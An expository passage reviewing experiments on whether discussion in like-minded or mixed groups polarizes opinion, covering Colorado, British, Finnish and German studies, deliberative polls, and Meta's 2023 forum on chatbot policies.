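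Deliberative polls do not regularly produce this pattern. Sunstein had stressed their balanced briefing materials as the reason, and Schkade and colleagues added two other differences. Their own groups had no moderator to keep the discussion open, and they had to try to reach a group decision, which participants in deliberative polls do not. This explanation is plausible, but the Colorado experiment could not test it because every group talked under the same conditions. Deliberative polls also assign people to groups at random, which might matter more than any of these differences.

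### Adding a comparison group

Later experiments supplied some of the missing comparisons. In *Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion* (Keating, Van Boven and Judd, 2016), like-minded students discussed politics for 15 minutes in groups of four to six. In the first experiment, about 80 undergraduates discussed whether Barack Obama or George W. Bush was the better president. The second involved about 350 students and the 2012 contest between Obama and Mitt Romney, and it included a control condition with no discussion. According to CU Boulder's *Like-minded discourse breeds extremism* (2016), discussion polarized people more than identifying with a group and thinking about their own attitudes did.

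This makes it less likely that the shifts in Colorado came only from answering the same questions twice. However, in the second experiment the researchers appointed a discussion leader with extreme views, which probably contributed to the groups' shifts. Conservatives again tended to move further than liberals. Keating suggested that Romney's supporters may have had more room to shift because they started more moderate, though she said the researchers did not know why.

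The students in the first experiment also did not notice that their attitudes had changed. Those in the second noticed some change but underestimated it, and by more than the students who had not talked. Keating and colleagues found that people used their new attitudes to reconstruct their old ones, so they remembered having been more extreme at the start than they were. A project therefore cannot rely on asking people at the end of a session whether it changed their values.

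Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023) ran the strongest test of like-minded against mixed groups in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*. They recruited Labour and Conservative supporters in England through Facebook and registered their hypotheses in advance. In late 2021, 724 people joined video sessions about the government's New Plan for Immigration, which would make it easier to remove asylum seekers who had arrived illegally. After a five-minute video, most of them talked for half an hour in groups of six to eight. The researchers used the alphabetical order of first names to assign people to either a group of their own party's supporters or an evenly mixed one.

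Each group had a facilitator who asked everyone for a brief opinion and then stepped in only to prompt more conversation, without trying to produce good deliberation. Nobody told participants which party the others supported, but most worked it out. In the single-party groups, 77 percent of Conservatives and 94 percent of Labour supporters said that most of the group voted the same way.

On a scale from 0 to 10, Conservatives in single-party groups moved 0.54 points further toward the plan than Conservatives in mixed groups, and Labour supporters in single-party groups moved 0.65 points further against it than those in mixed groups. Together, these shifts widened the gap between the parties by about 1.2 points, even though they started far apart, at 7.8 and 2.2. The effects are about 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is smaller than the average shift in Colorado but much easier to attribute to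 who was in the group.

A difference between like-minded and mixed groups could mean that like-minded discussion made views more extreme or that mixed discussion moderated them. As a rough baseline, Hobolt and colleagues had 66 people (20 Conservatives and 46 Labour supporters) watch the video without discussing it. Compared with them, Conservatives in single-party groups moved 0.69 points toward the plan, and Labour supporters in such groups moved 0.89 points against it. There is no sign that mixed groups moderated views of the policy. Like-minded discussion therefore seems to have made views more extreme, but the baseline group is too small for much confidence.

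The effect also appears in typed conversations. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 391 anonymous text chats, each with three Americans, about policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Average extremity rose from 2.08 to 2.39 in groups whose members all took the same side, but did not change significantly in groups with both sides present. The shift occurred even though participants had first read a short neutral primer.

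Li and colleagues wanted both sides in every group and formed one-sided groups only when they could not find enough opponents. More than half the groups discussing federal funding for public broadcasting were one-sided, compared with about 17 percent of those discussing facial recognition. The difference between one-sided and mixed groups may therefore reflect the topic as well as who was in the group. An AI project could easily have the same problem, because nearly all of its recruits will be on one side of some questions about chatbots.

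### When like-minded groups become more moderate

A laboratory experiment with real money produced the opposite result. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 people divided money between themselves and a local refugee organization. The researchers formed like-minded and mixed groups. Some groups had to decide unanimously, and others used the median of their members' choices. Discussion brought the allocations closer to a fair division under both rules, even in like-minded groups. Selfish people in mixed groups changed the most, keeping much less for themselves, while generous people in those groups kept slightly more.

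This is hard to reconcile with Sunstein's law. Perhaps one side has an advantage in any group, as with punitive damages, here because people are embarrassed to argue aloud for keeping money. If so, to predict where a group will go, an organizer may need to know which position is easier to defend in front of others as well as which way the group leans. On a question such as whether a chatbot should put its user's interests ahead of a stranger's, even fairly self-interested people might agree on a generous rule after discussion.

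The moderation disappeared when participants went back to deciding alone, whereas in Colorado private opinions moved too. The two experiments asked for very different things, since raising a rating of affirmative action from 5 to 6 is free, while giving to refugees costs money. The later experiment shows that a group can sincerely agree on a division that its members won't stick to by themselves. A developer who kept only the group's answer would not learn that the members choose differently alone.

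### Whether talk makes people surer

The jury and Colorado studies measured what people favored, not how sure they were, so the experiments provide much less evidence about whether views harden than about whether they change.

*How group discussions create strong attitudes and strong partisans* (Levendusky, Druckman and McLain, 2016) reports an experiment that linked discussion among members of one party to stronger attitudes and a stronger attachment to the party. Hobolt and colleagues draw on this work to argue that people feel closer to their own party when everyone they talk to supports it.

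The British experiment supports part of this. People's attachment to their own party rose significantly more in single-party groups than in mixed groups, as measured on a five-point scale with items such as saying "we" instead of "they". Labour supporters accounted for essentially all of that effect. Conservatives showed no sign of it, although their views on immigration had shifted about as much. Hobolt and colleagues speculate that supporters of a party in opposition have more need to reaffirm their loyalty. The Conservative result suggests that a group's position can move without its members becoming more loyal to their side.

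Feelings about the parties changed for a different reason than views of the policy did. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward each party on a 100-point scale. The gap between the two ratings grew by about 2 points in single-party groups and shrank by 3.2 points in mixed ones. More than half the difference between the two kinds of group therefore came from people in mixed groups becoming less hostile to the other party or less devoted to their own.

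If agreement makes people surer, those who regularly talk with people they disagree with should hold weaker attitudes. *Do disagreeable political discussion networks undermine attitude strength?* (Robison, Leeper and Druckman, 2016) found no evidence of this in a large representative survey covering many political issues. The study was not an experiment, and it could have missed a real effect if people with strong opinions are more willing to keep friends who argue with them. But the finding still counts against the idea that regular disagreement weakens people's convictions.

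Most of the experimental evidence on hardening concerns people who already support a political party and so bring a loyalty to the discussion. Few people have a comparable loyalty when they are asked whether a chatbot should remember private conversations, so a group might become more extreme on that question without becoming more committed.

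## Experiments that change the rules or the mix of people

Every Colorado group was like-minded, had no moderator and had to try to agree, so the experiment could not show which of these features caused the shift. Researchers in Finland later ran two experiments that each varied one feature, first who was in the group and then the rules of the conversation.

### Like-minded groups with rules and a moderator

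In the spring of 2012, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä ran an experiment on immigration policy in the Turku region, reported in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (2013). They first sent a survey to 12,000 randomly chosen adults, and 4,681 replied. Its 14 questions asked, for example, whether Finland should take more immigrants and whether the respondent would accept an immigrant as a family member. The researchers added up the answers into a score from 0 to 14, with higher scores meaning more permissive views. They classed people who scored below 6.7 as opponents of immigration and those above 8.3 as supporters, and dropped everyone in between.

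The researchers randomly assigned volunteers from each side to a like-minded group, a mixed group or a control group that only answered the surveys. In the end, 207 people joined the discussions and 369 served as controls. Most groups had eight members, and every mixed group had four opponents and four supporters. Participants were not told how the groups had been formed.

All the groups, like-minded or mixed, followed the same procedure. Participants first saw a slide show of basic facts about migration and residence permits. It left out contested statistics, such as those on crime and unemployment. A trained moderator then read out the discussion rules, which were to respect other opinions, give reasons for one's own and stay open to other points of view. Each member proposed a theme, and the group discussed these for about four hours, including lunch. The moderator stepped in mainly when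 someone dominated or withdrew, or when the conversation stalled. The groups did not vote or write a joint statement.

| Average score, 0 to 14 | People | Before | After | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents, like-minded groups | 42 | 5.05 | 5.73 | 6.15 |
| Opponents, mixed groups | 44 | 4.33 | 6.12 | 6.32 |
| Opponents, no discussion | 194 | 4.21 | 4.70 | not asked |
| Supporters, like-minded groups | 77 | 10.44 | 10.73 | 10.60 |
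| Supporters, mixed groups | 44 | 9.95 | 9.90 | 10.04 |
| Supporters, no discussion | 175 | 10.06 | 9.55 | not asked |

Opponents of immigration who talked only to other opponents became more permissive by 0.67 points, and four of their five groups moved in that direction. Under Sunstein's law, they should have become more hostile. Supporters in like-minded groups did polarize, but only by 0.29 points. In mixed groups, opponents became more permissive by 1.8 points, while supporters hardly moved.

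With 7.5 as the dividing line between opponents and supporters, 20 of the 86 opponents had become supporters by the end of the day, 14 from mixed groups and six from like-minded ones. Three weeks later the total was 24, including 11 from like-minded groups. No supporter had become an opponent by the end of the discussion.

### The people who stayed at home

The control group makes these results harder to interpret, because its members moved too. Among people who only filled in surveys, opponents became 0.49 points more permissive and supporters became 0.51 points less permissive. The first survey may have got them thinking, but regression to the mean would produce some movement toward the middle even if nobody's opinion had changed. The researchers used the same answers to sort people into groups and to measure their starting positions. Some people with low scores had probably answered more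 harshly than they usually would, and they would tend to score higher the next time.

Comparing those who talked with the control group, who stayed at home, is therefore fairer. Opponents in like-minded groups moved only 0.18 points more than opponents who stayed at home, while those in mixed groups moved 1.3 points more. Supporters in like-minded groups moved outward by 0.29 points, while supporters who stayed at home moved inward by 0.51, a difference of 0.80. On a scale from 0 to 1, that difference is about 0.06, roughly the same as the effect Hobolt and colleagues found in single-party groups in Britain.

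The distance between the two sides shrank by about 1.0 point among people who stayed at home, by about 0.4 among those in like-minded groups, and by more than 1.8 among those in mixed groups. Like-minded discussion may therefore have left the two sides about 0.6 points further apart than no discussion would have, which is 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. The same calculation for the British experiment gives about 0.16, although its no-discussion group was very small.

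Subtracting the full 0.49 is a rough correction and probably takes away too much. The opponents in the like-minded groups started out milder than those in the control group, so regression to the mean should have moved them less. These opponents did not become more hostile, but the evidence that talking to one another made them more tolerant is weaker than it appears from the raw figures. They continued to soften over the next three weeks, but there is no later survey of the control group for comparison.

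The researchers invited 183 people from each side, but only 86 opponents came, compared with 121 supporters. The opponents who came had an average score of 4.68, while the 97 who stayed away averaged about 4.0, so the strongest opponents were underrepresented in the discussions. Groups that included more of them might have behaved differently.

Among the opponents who did come, though, the more extreme ones moved the most. Those who had started below 5 became more permissive, by over 1.2 points in like-minded groups and over 2 points in mixed ones. Regression to the mean would account for part of this. Among supporters in like-minded groups, the milder ones moved 0.67 points toward the extreme and the most committed stayed where they were. The supporters' results fit Turner and Smaldino's idea about stubborn extremists, but the opponents showed the opposite pattern.

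### Why opponents of immigration softened

Learning does not seem to explain why the opponents softened. The share of immigration questions that participants answered correctly rose from 43 to 63 percent, by similar amounts in all four kinds of group, but nearly all the improvement was on facts from the briefing. On questions that the briefing did not cover, people in like-minded groups went from 33 percent correct to 32 percent. Participants seem to have learned few facts of the kind the quiz tested from the conversation itself, and Grönlund and colleagues found that people who learned more did not change their opinions more. Learning was related to opinion change only among supporters in like-minded groups, where those who learned little became more supportive and those who learned more did not.

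The researchers think the way people discussed the issue is the most likely cause. It is awkward to rely on an argument that amounts to disliking foreigners when participants are expected to give reasons and show respect. Opponents of immigration might therefore have seen their weakest arguments fail, even in a group where everyone agreed with them. If so, the case for immigration had an advantage in every group, much as the case for higher damages does on a jury.

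People may also have given the answer they thought was respectable. But the surveys were anonymous, and opponents at home presumably felt some of the same pressure but moved less than those in mixed groups. Opponents were also still more permissive three weeks later, which suggests that they were not just being polite in front of a moderator. The explanation is still possible, and it would be hard to tell someone who dropped an opinion because she couldn't defend it from someone who learned not to admit to it.

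Empathy may have contributed to the change. *Empathy in a Citizen Deliberation Experiment* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2017) reports that participants' empathy toward immigrants grew during the discussion. Having an immigrant in the group also seems to have mattered. The 28 opponents who did moved about 0.8 points further in the permissive direction than other opponents, after allowing for whether the group was mixed. An immigrant can describe from experience what a policy does to people, which a group of Finns who share an opinion about immigration may not be able to do.

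In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) compared the people in the same experiment who became more extreme with those who became more moderate. They too found a link with the presence of immigrants, as participants were more likely to move against immigration where few immigrants took part. The two sets of people did not differ in their social backgrounds or in their cognitive and emotional profiles. Both had learned during the discussion and showed fairly high empathy, and group pressure seemed to make little difference to either.

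Lindell and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating polarization as a suspicious result and moderation as a good one. Their findings make it harder to assume that everyone who moved toward an extreme was just swayed by the group. But learning and empathy are signs that a discussion went well, and they don't establish that a particular person ended up closer to her full-consideration attitude. Learning did little to predict opinion change in this experiment, so she could have learned several facts and changed her mind for some other reason.

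### Changing only the rules

Every group that discussed immigration had a moderator and rules, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without them. The second Finnish experiment, held in November 2014, was designed to test this. Its groups discussed the status of Swedish, an official language of Finland that only about 5 percent of the population speak. Children at Finnish-speaking schools have to study Swedish, and a public campaign to make those lessons voluntary was in the news at the time.

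Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan* ("Conversations about Swedish"), report on 187 Finnish speakers, again selected using a survey scored from 0 to 14. This time all the groups were like-minded, with some made up of people favorable to Swedish and others of people critical of it. The researchers randomly chose which groups would have rules and an active moderator. Everyone received the same neutral fact sheet and talked for two hours, in person or by webcam. In the groups without rules, a member of the research team was present but did not guide the conversation.

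In this design, chance alone determined which groups had rules and a moderator, and everything else was the same in both kinds of group. If agreement among the members makes opinions more extreme, it should do so with or without a moderator. Any effect of the fact sheet, the topic or the awareness of being observed should also appear in both. A difference between the two kinds of group that is too large to be luck must therefore come from the rules and the moderator.

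There were five rules. Everyone should be able to take part equally. There are no right or wrong opinions, and nobody has the final truth. People should try to give reasons for what they think. They should treat each other with respect, and be open to other opinions and to the fact that people in the wider society disagree about the question. They should try to put themselves in other people's position. So the rules reminded members that some people disagreed with the group's view, even though no such person was in the room.

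| Average score, 0 to 14 | Before, with rules | Change | Before, without rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical of Swedish | 4.15 | +0.32 | 4.15 | −0.25 |
| Favorable to Swedish | 10.24 | −0.03 | 10.18 | +0.37 |

Both camps moved outward without rules, but with rules the critics moved inward and the favorable groups barely moved. Across both camps, Lindell and colleagues found an outward shift of 0.31 points in the groups without rules and an inward shift of 0.16 points in the groups with them. The English-language account of the experiment, *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), likewise concludes that free discussion polarized the groups and that deliberative norms prevented it.

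The effect is small. The two conditions differ by 0.47 points out of 14, or about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. The researchers also used a lenient statistical standard, testing only for changes in the direction they had predicted and accepting results that chance would produce up to one time in ten. The combined difference would pass a stricter test, but the outward shift among critics in the groups without rules does not pass even the lenient one. The tests also treat participants as independent, although group members influenced one another over two hours of discussion, so the results are somewhat less certain than they look.

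The researchers again used the survey that selected people as their starting point, and they had no control group that answered both surveys. Regression to the mean should be the same in groups with and without rules, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them, but it does affect the claim that rules prevent polarization. If people would have drifted half a point toward the middle without discussion, as they did in the immigration experiment, then discussion pushed opinions outward by about 0.8 points without rules and about 0.3 points with them. The rules would then have reduced polarization without eliminating it. The half point comes from a different topic and may be wrong for this one, but some drift is likely.

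The rules made the most consistent difference on questions about schools, where all three statements gave different results in the two conditions. For example, people who were favorable to Swedish came to agree more that studying it should be voluntary when their group had rules, and slightly less when it didn't. Opinions on whether it would be sad if Swedish disappeared from Finland changed little in either condition. The effect on schools is a little surprising, because people were already arguing about that part of the issue in public, and opinions on familiar controversies usually change least. Lindell and colleagues suggest that the groups may have talked about schools more than about anything else.

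The experiment tested the rules and the moderator together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In the British experiment, single-party groups polarized even though they had facilitators, which suggests that having someone in charge who makes sure people speak is not enough to prevent polarization.

### When everyone knows what a fair answer looks like

Moderation occurred in the Finnish groups' structured discussions, but it also occurred in an experiment where people had only a chat window to discuss how to divide money between themselves and a refugee organization. *Deliberation and Polarization* summarizes the experiment, and *Deliberation in Group Decisions* (Jachimowicz and Puppe, 2025) gives the details. The participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, Germany, each had 10 points worth 50 cents apiece. They first decided alone how many to keep. They then discussed the question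 in anonymous text chats in groups of three and voted, and finally decided alone again.

| Average points kept | Alone, first time | Vote in the group | Alone, second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish people, like-minded groups | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Generous people, like-minded groups | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| Selfish people, mixed groups | 8.81 | 6.52 | 8.45 |
| Generous people, mixed groups | 3.16 | 3.86 | 3.26 |

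The selfish groups moved toward the middle by almost two points. The change among generous people in like-minded groups was too small to distinguish from chance, but they showed no sign of becoming more extreme. Regression to the mean explains little of this, because it would also have affected the second private decision, when people mostly went back to their original choices.

Unlike political opinions, divisions of money include one that almost everyone recognizes as fair, an even split. A person can propose it without defending it, but anyone who objected would have to explain why. Many of the chats seem to have gone this way. The groups could talk for 15 minutes but took only about five on average, and in some of them the first proposal was uncontroversial and there was no real debate. Appeals to fairness were more common than arguments for keeping more or for keeping less. Some selfish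 participants also hid what they had chosen alone.

Social comparison could therefore be at work here even though people moved toward the middle. People in Stoner's groups wanted to seem at least as bold as the rest, while people in these chats probably wanted to seem at least as fair. Nobody had told them how the researchers formed the groups, so a selfish person couldn't know that the other two were just as selfish. In an argument about immigration, the two sides wouldn't agree on which score between 0 and 14 is the decent one. Opponents and supporters may each admire people who are firmly on their own side, in which case the same wish to look good would push the two camps apart.

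Another, simpler difference is how much room people had to become more extreme. Selfish people in like-minded groups had kept 9.04 out of a possible 10 points on average, so they could become less than one point more selfish but up to nine points more generous. The Finnish opponents of immigration averaged about 5 on a scale that goes down to 0, so they could easily have moved lower.

Jachimowicz and Puppe take the return to private choices as evidence that nobody had been persuaded and that people had followed a norm only while they were with others. If that is right, the moderation also came from social dynamics, and a group that moves toward the middle may be no closer to what its members value than one that moves to an extreme. Alternatively, the members may have thought the fair division was right but found it easier to act on that belief when others were doing the same.

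The comparison between like-minded and mixed groups is less reliable than the overall result. The researchers had planned to classify anyone who kept more than five points as selfish, but after seeing the first round they raised the cutoff to six, the median choice. Someone who split the points evenly therefore counts as generous, and the new cutoff changed how both individuals and groups were labeled.

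The voting rule made little difference overall. Members voted to keep an average of 5.3 points when the group had to be unanimous and 5.7 when the median vote decided. The gap was wider in like-minded selfish groups, at 6.8 points under unanimity and 7.6 under the median rule. The need to agree is one possible cause of the polarization in Colorado, but here requiring unanimity went with more moderate choices. However, every group had to reach some decision, and even under the median rule 29 of the 37 groups ended up voting unanimously, so the experiment provides little evidence about groups that don't have to decide anything.

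### The designs side by side

| | Mix of people | Rules and moderator | Briefing | Group decision | Time to talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Like-minded only | None | None | Groups tried to agree | 15 minutes per issue |
| Immigration | Like-minded or mixed | All groups | All groups | None | About 4 hours |
| Swedish language | Like-minded only | Some groups, by lot | All groups | None | 2 hours |
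| Dividing money | Like-minded or mixed | None | None | Unanimity or median | Up to 15 minutes |

The immigration experiment and Schkade and colleagues' Colorado experiment differ in country, topic and almost every column of the table, so comparing them does not show that rules and moderators stop like-minded groups from polarizing. The Finnish groups that discussed Swedish without rules make a better comparison with Colorado, because they also lacked an active moderator. They polarized by about 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.09 in Colorado, which also had no control group. Adding back half a point of hidden drift toward the middle raises the Finnish figure to about 0.06. With either figure, the absence of rules and a moderator does not seem to account for the whole Colorado effect. The rest could come from the lack of a briefing, the pressure to agree, the short discussions or the choice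 of issues, but no experiment here varied any of these separately.

The two Finnish experiments allow a rough comparison between the effects of mixing people and of adding rules, because both used a 14-point scale and similar methods. In the immigration experiment, mixed groups shifted opponents an extra 1.1 points toward the other side compared with like-minded groups, and supporters an extra 0.35. Three weeks later these differences had fallen to about 0.9 and less than 0.1. In the language experiment, rules and a moderator shifted critics an extra 0.57 points toward the middle and favorable groups an extra 0.40. The two effects are similar in size on average, although mixing mainly affected opponents while the rules affected both sides. The comparison probably overstates the effect of mixing a little, because opponents in the mixed groups happened to start further out and so were likely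 to regress more toward the mean.

The research lacks an experiment that varies both at once, with like-minded and mixed groups discussing the same question, some with rules and some without. Rules might matter less in a mixed group, where the members can supply the objections themselves, or they might matter more, because people who disagree are more likely to quarrel. There is a sign of this in the immigration data. Even with a moderator in the room, some participants in mixed groups said that others had interrupted or dominated, or that they had found it hard to listen to people who disagreed with them. These participants moved less in the permissive direction than the rest.

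## Deliberative polls, including those about chatbots

The Finnish researchers varied either the mix of people or the rules. Deliberative polls combine mixed groups with rules and a moderator, add a panel of experts, and never ask the group to decide anything, so it is hard to say which feature causes their effects. But several AI companies have chosen this format for consulting the public, and researchers have measured its effects on opinion in hundreds of groups.

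### How a deliberative poll runs

James Fishkin, who now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised deliberative polling in 1988. In *How College Students Can Depolarize*, Khan and Siu count more than 150 projects in over 50 countries since then.

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after a balanced briefing and moderated discussion. Organizers pay people to attend, partly to draw those with no interest in the topic, and randomly assign participants to small groups. Toward the end of a discussion, each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who hold competing views. Participants give their final answers in private.

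Moderators discourage participants from announcing which option they prefer. A participant can say that stored conversations would help a chatbot give better advice, but nobody asks for a show of hands on whether to store them. If people change their views partly because they compare their positions with everyone else's, this should give them fewer positions to compare.

Stanford now runs many of its polls online, with software as the moderator. Participants join a queue to speak and usually get 45 seconds each. The software prompts people who have been quiet, steps in when someone is uncivil, and keeps the proposal and the main arguments on the screen. Staff can watch several groups at once.

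### What 21 polls found

The study by Luskin and colleagues pools 21 polls on subjects ranging from crime to health care. Eleven took place in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union, and one each in Australia, Bulgaria and China. The polls involved 5,736 people in 372 groups, or about 15 per group. Most groups discussed several issues, which gives 2,601 group-issue pairs.

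On average, groups moved slightly toward the middle, with a mean polarization of −0.022 on the 0-to-1 scale. Groups polarized in 45 percent of the pairs. In Colorado, like-minded groups without a moderator polarized by about 0.09. Homogenization averaged 0.013, and views became more alike in about 60 percent of the pairs. The correlation between polarization and homogenization was only 0.36 in these polls, although Sunstein expected the two to occur together.

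Many people changed their minds, but the averages are close to zero because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The average participant's score moved by 0.20 in one direction or the other, and the average group's mean moved by 0.09, about as far as in Colorado. Combining these figures suggests that polarizing groups shifted by about 0.08 and moderating groups by about 0.10. Some of this movement is noise, since 15 people rarely give the same average twice. Still, a developer who ran only one group in this format could easily see a shift as large as Colorado's.

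Luskin and colleagues also tested for what they call domination, in which a group's average moves toward the initial views of its men, or of its richer or better-educated members. They found hardly any. The average shift toward the men's position was 0.008, and the average shift relative to the better-educated members was slightly away from them. The advantaged and disadvantaged moved toward each other, and the advantaged moved a little further. This weakens one argument for sessions that include only women or only poorer people, at least where a moderator protects quieter members. The results don't show whether women or poorer people would have raised different subjects among themselves.

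The organizers filled the groups at random from broad samples, so on any issue that divided the public, most groups would have included people from both sides. Luskin and colleagues list random assignment among the likely reasons for their results, along with the absence of a group decision and the ban on announcing positions. Because the polls they studied shared these features, the data cannot show what would happen if an organizer kept the briefing and the experts but recruited only people who already agreed.

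America in One Room, a deliberative poll of American voters in September 2019, tested the format on people with strong party loyalties. Khan and Siu report that several progressive economic proposals lost support among Democrats and that conservatives became more moderate on health care. The groups were again mixed, so a Democrat who came to doubt an expensive program may have heard the objection from a Republican in the same group.

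According to *Beyond Polarization*, a broader review by Caluwaerts and colleagues (2023) found more mixed results. Of the 80 papers they examined on deliberation and polarization, about as many reported an increase in polarization as a decrease. This split can't be read as the odds that a particular session will polarize, because researchers define polarization in many ways and the papers cover very different kinds of discussion.

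### Students who mostly leaned left

The closest thing to a deliberative poll of similar people is Shaping Our Future, an online event for young Americans in May 2021. Khan and Siu analyzed the 541 participants who had attended college. In the full sample of 617 people, 61 percent were Democrats and 7 percent were Republicans. Participants discussed 12 proposals on climate, the economy and voting, with the usual briefing and expert panels.

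Average support moved toward the middle on seven of the 12 proposals. Three of those shifts were statistically significant, two on the minimum wage and one on electing the president by national popular vote. Support for changes to the voting system, such as ranked-choice voting, became more extreme.

Seven out of 12 is about what chance would produce, but Sunstein's law predicts much more outward movement in such a one-sided sample. Khan and Siu also report that 91 percent of participants moderated on at least one proposal. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone with only a 20 percent chance of moving inward on each of 12 questions would have a 93 percent chance of doing so at least once.

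The most relevant comparison is between liberal-only rooms and rooms with at least one conservative. Khan and Siu asked participants to place themselves on a scale from 0 (completely liberal) to 10 (completely conservative), and called a room "liberal-only" if nobody in it chose 6 or higher. In these rooms, opinions on the economic proposals mostly stayed the same or moderated, while some other opinions became more extreme. Opinions moderated more in rooms with at least one conservative. Democrats also became less hostile to the Republican Party, even in liberal-only rooms. In Hobolt and colleagues' British experiment, single-party groups without a briefing or experts became more polarized.

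This is encouraging, but a room would count as "liberal-only" even if all its members put themselves at 5, the exact midpoint. Liberals can also disagree about whether to give every adult $1,000 a month. The rooms were liberal-only by chance. The event had no control group, so some of the movement might have occurred without discussion. The study shows that a politically lopsided room need not become more extreme when its members have balanced information and can question experts, but it provides little evidence about a room whose members all begin with the same answer.

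### What people said and what they later thought

*Beyond Polarization* analyzes transcripts from the same student event, so its evidence is not independent of Khan and Siu's study. It covers 116 rooms and 6,232 statements on eight of the proposals. A language model labeled each statement as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2), and the researchers compared each room's average with how far opinion in the room moved. Such labels are hard to assign, and when four people labeled 40 of the statements, all four agreed on only 15. The model's labels were at least as close to the human consensus as a typical rater's.

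Opinion moved further toward a proposal in rooms where people voiced more support for it. Each extra point of average support was associated with a rise of 1.60 points in opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10. Rooms seldom differed by a whole point of support, but a half-point difference would correspond to a difference of 0.8 points in opinion. Among people who said nothing about a proposal, the rise per extra point of support was 1.19 points.

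This may not be persuasion by argument, even among the silent participants, who can't have been echoing their own speeches. A supportive statement usually gives listeners a reason to favor the proposal and also shows that the speaker favors it. A silent participant could change her answer because of the arguments or because she learned which view the group favored. Some speakers may also have changed their minds while reading the briefing, in which case their statements didn't cause the change but resulted from it.

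The link between support and opinion was stronger in rooms where people backed up their points with examples or anecdotes. This suggests persuasion, because the quality of the justification should not matter if listeners only wanted to side with the majority. However, a speaker with a vivid example may also seem more committed, and good storytellers were not randomly assigned to rooms. Whether a statement added anything new made no detectable difference. This counts somewhat against the theory that groups shift because members hear arguments they didn't know, but the estimate is imprecise enough that novelty could matter almost as much as justification.

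Whatever the cause, which room a student was in seems to have mattered a good deal. The organizers assigned students to rooms at random, so it was luck whether a student spent the session with people who praised a wealth tax or people who doubted it. If the discussion changed her mind, her final survey answer partly reflected which room she had been in. These chance differences mostly average out across 116 rooms, but they wouldn't across three or four.

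### The effect of being asked twice

Meta's public consultations, which it calls Community Forums, use the same platform and do have control groups. The 2022 forum was about bullying and harassment in the company's virtual worlds and involved more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. The 2023 forum was about chatbots and drew participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In both, a control group answered the two surveys without reading the briefing or joining a discussion.

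*Beyond Polarization* uses these forums to study whether people keep their places relative to one another. Its measure is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of participants and check whether the person who gave the higher score on a question in the first survey also gave the higher score in the second. Then

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

The researchers break ties consistently, so every pair counts as either keeping its order or reversing it. Tau is 1 if nobody changes rank, even if the whole sample becomes more favorable or more united. It is 0 if half of the pairs reverse.

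On the typical question in the 2023 forum, tau was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, who only answered the surveys. This means that about 34 of every 100 pairs changed order among participants, compared with 31 in the control group, so most of the reordering happened without any discussion. The difference between the groups was small but very consistent, with tau lower among participants on 41 of the 44 questions.

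The spread of opinion behaved in a similar way. Its usual measure here is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

| Change on the typical question | Took part | Surveys only |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 forum: variance | −4.0% | −6.8% |
| 2023 forum: variance | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| 2022 forum: questions where variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 |
| 2023 forum: questions where variance rose | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

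People's views became more alike just from answering the same questions twice. Random variation would not explain this, because as some people with extreme scores moved toward the middle, others would move out to replace them. Perhaps the first survey started people thinking, and they then gave fewer extreme answers. Researchers who survey people before and after a session should expect some narrowing of views from the repeated survey alone, and without a control group they would attribute all of it to the discussion.

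That includes the 21 pooled polls. If the typical spread within a group was about 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, a 6 or 7 percent fall in variance would produce homogenization of 0.007 to 0.009. Luskin and colleagues found 0.013. More than half of the homogenization they observed might have occurred even if no one had attended, though the comparison is rough because the surveys and populations differ.

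In the 2022 forum, discussion often left people further apart than they would have been without it. *Beyond Polarization* argues that such results fit neither growing consensus nor growing division, and it interprets the lower tau as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of drifting toward agreement.

The figures have another possible explanation, because they describe the whole sample rather than each room. For example, two people in one room might start at 4 and 6, and two people in another at 5 and 7. If everyone in the first room then goes up three points and everyone in the second goes down three, the scores become 7 and 9 in the first room and 2 and 4 in the second. The order within each room is unchanged, but three of the six pairs in the whole sample have reversed, so tau is 0. Pure conformity could produce this result if different rooms conformed to different views.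 Opinions could also converge within every room while the spread across the whole sample stayed the same. To find out whether people homogenized in these forums, a researcher would need to calculate the spread within each room.

### What people concluded about chatbots in 2023

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the full results of the 2023 forum. Over a weekend in October, 1,545 people discussed 38 proposals, and another 1,108 served as controls. The organizers recruited each national sample separately and held the discussions in the national language, so the forum was in effect four deliberative polls with the same agenda.

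| In favor after discussion | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 30% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 83% | 81% | 88% | 78% |
| Be as humanlike as possible without telling the user | 24% | 15% | 19% | 19% |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 63% | 58% | 62% | 52% |
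| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, with no romance | 78% | 78% | 77% | 73% |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 73% | 66% | 66% | 67% |

People in all four countries cared a great deal about whether users were informed. They would accept a chatbot with a memory or a humanlike manner, as long as it didn't hide these things. They were less sure how often a chatbot should identify itself. Support for a reminder with every reply fell from 34 to 19 percent in the United States and from 22 to 6 percent in Spain, with most of that support shifting to occasional reminders or a single notice at registration. People seem to have considered how this would work in practice, since a constant reminder sounds responsible but would be tedious to read dozens of times in an evening.

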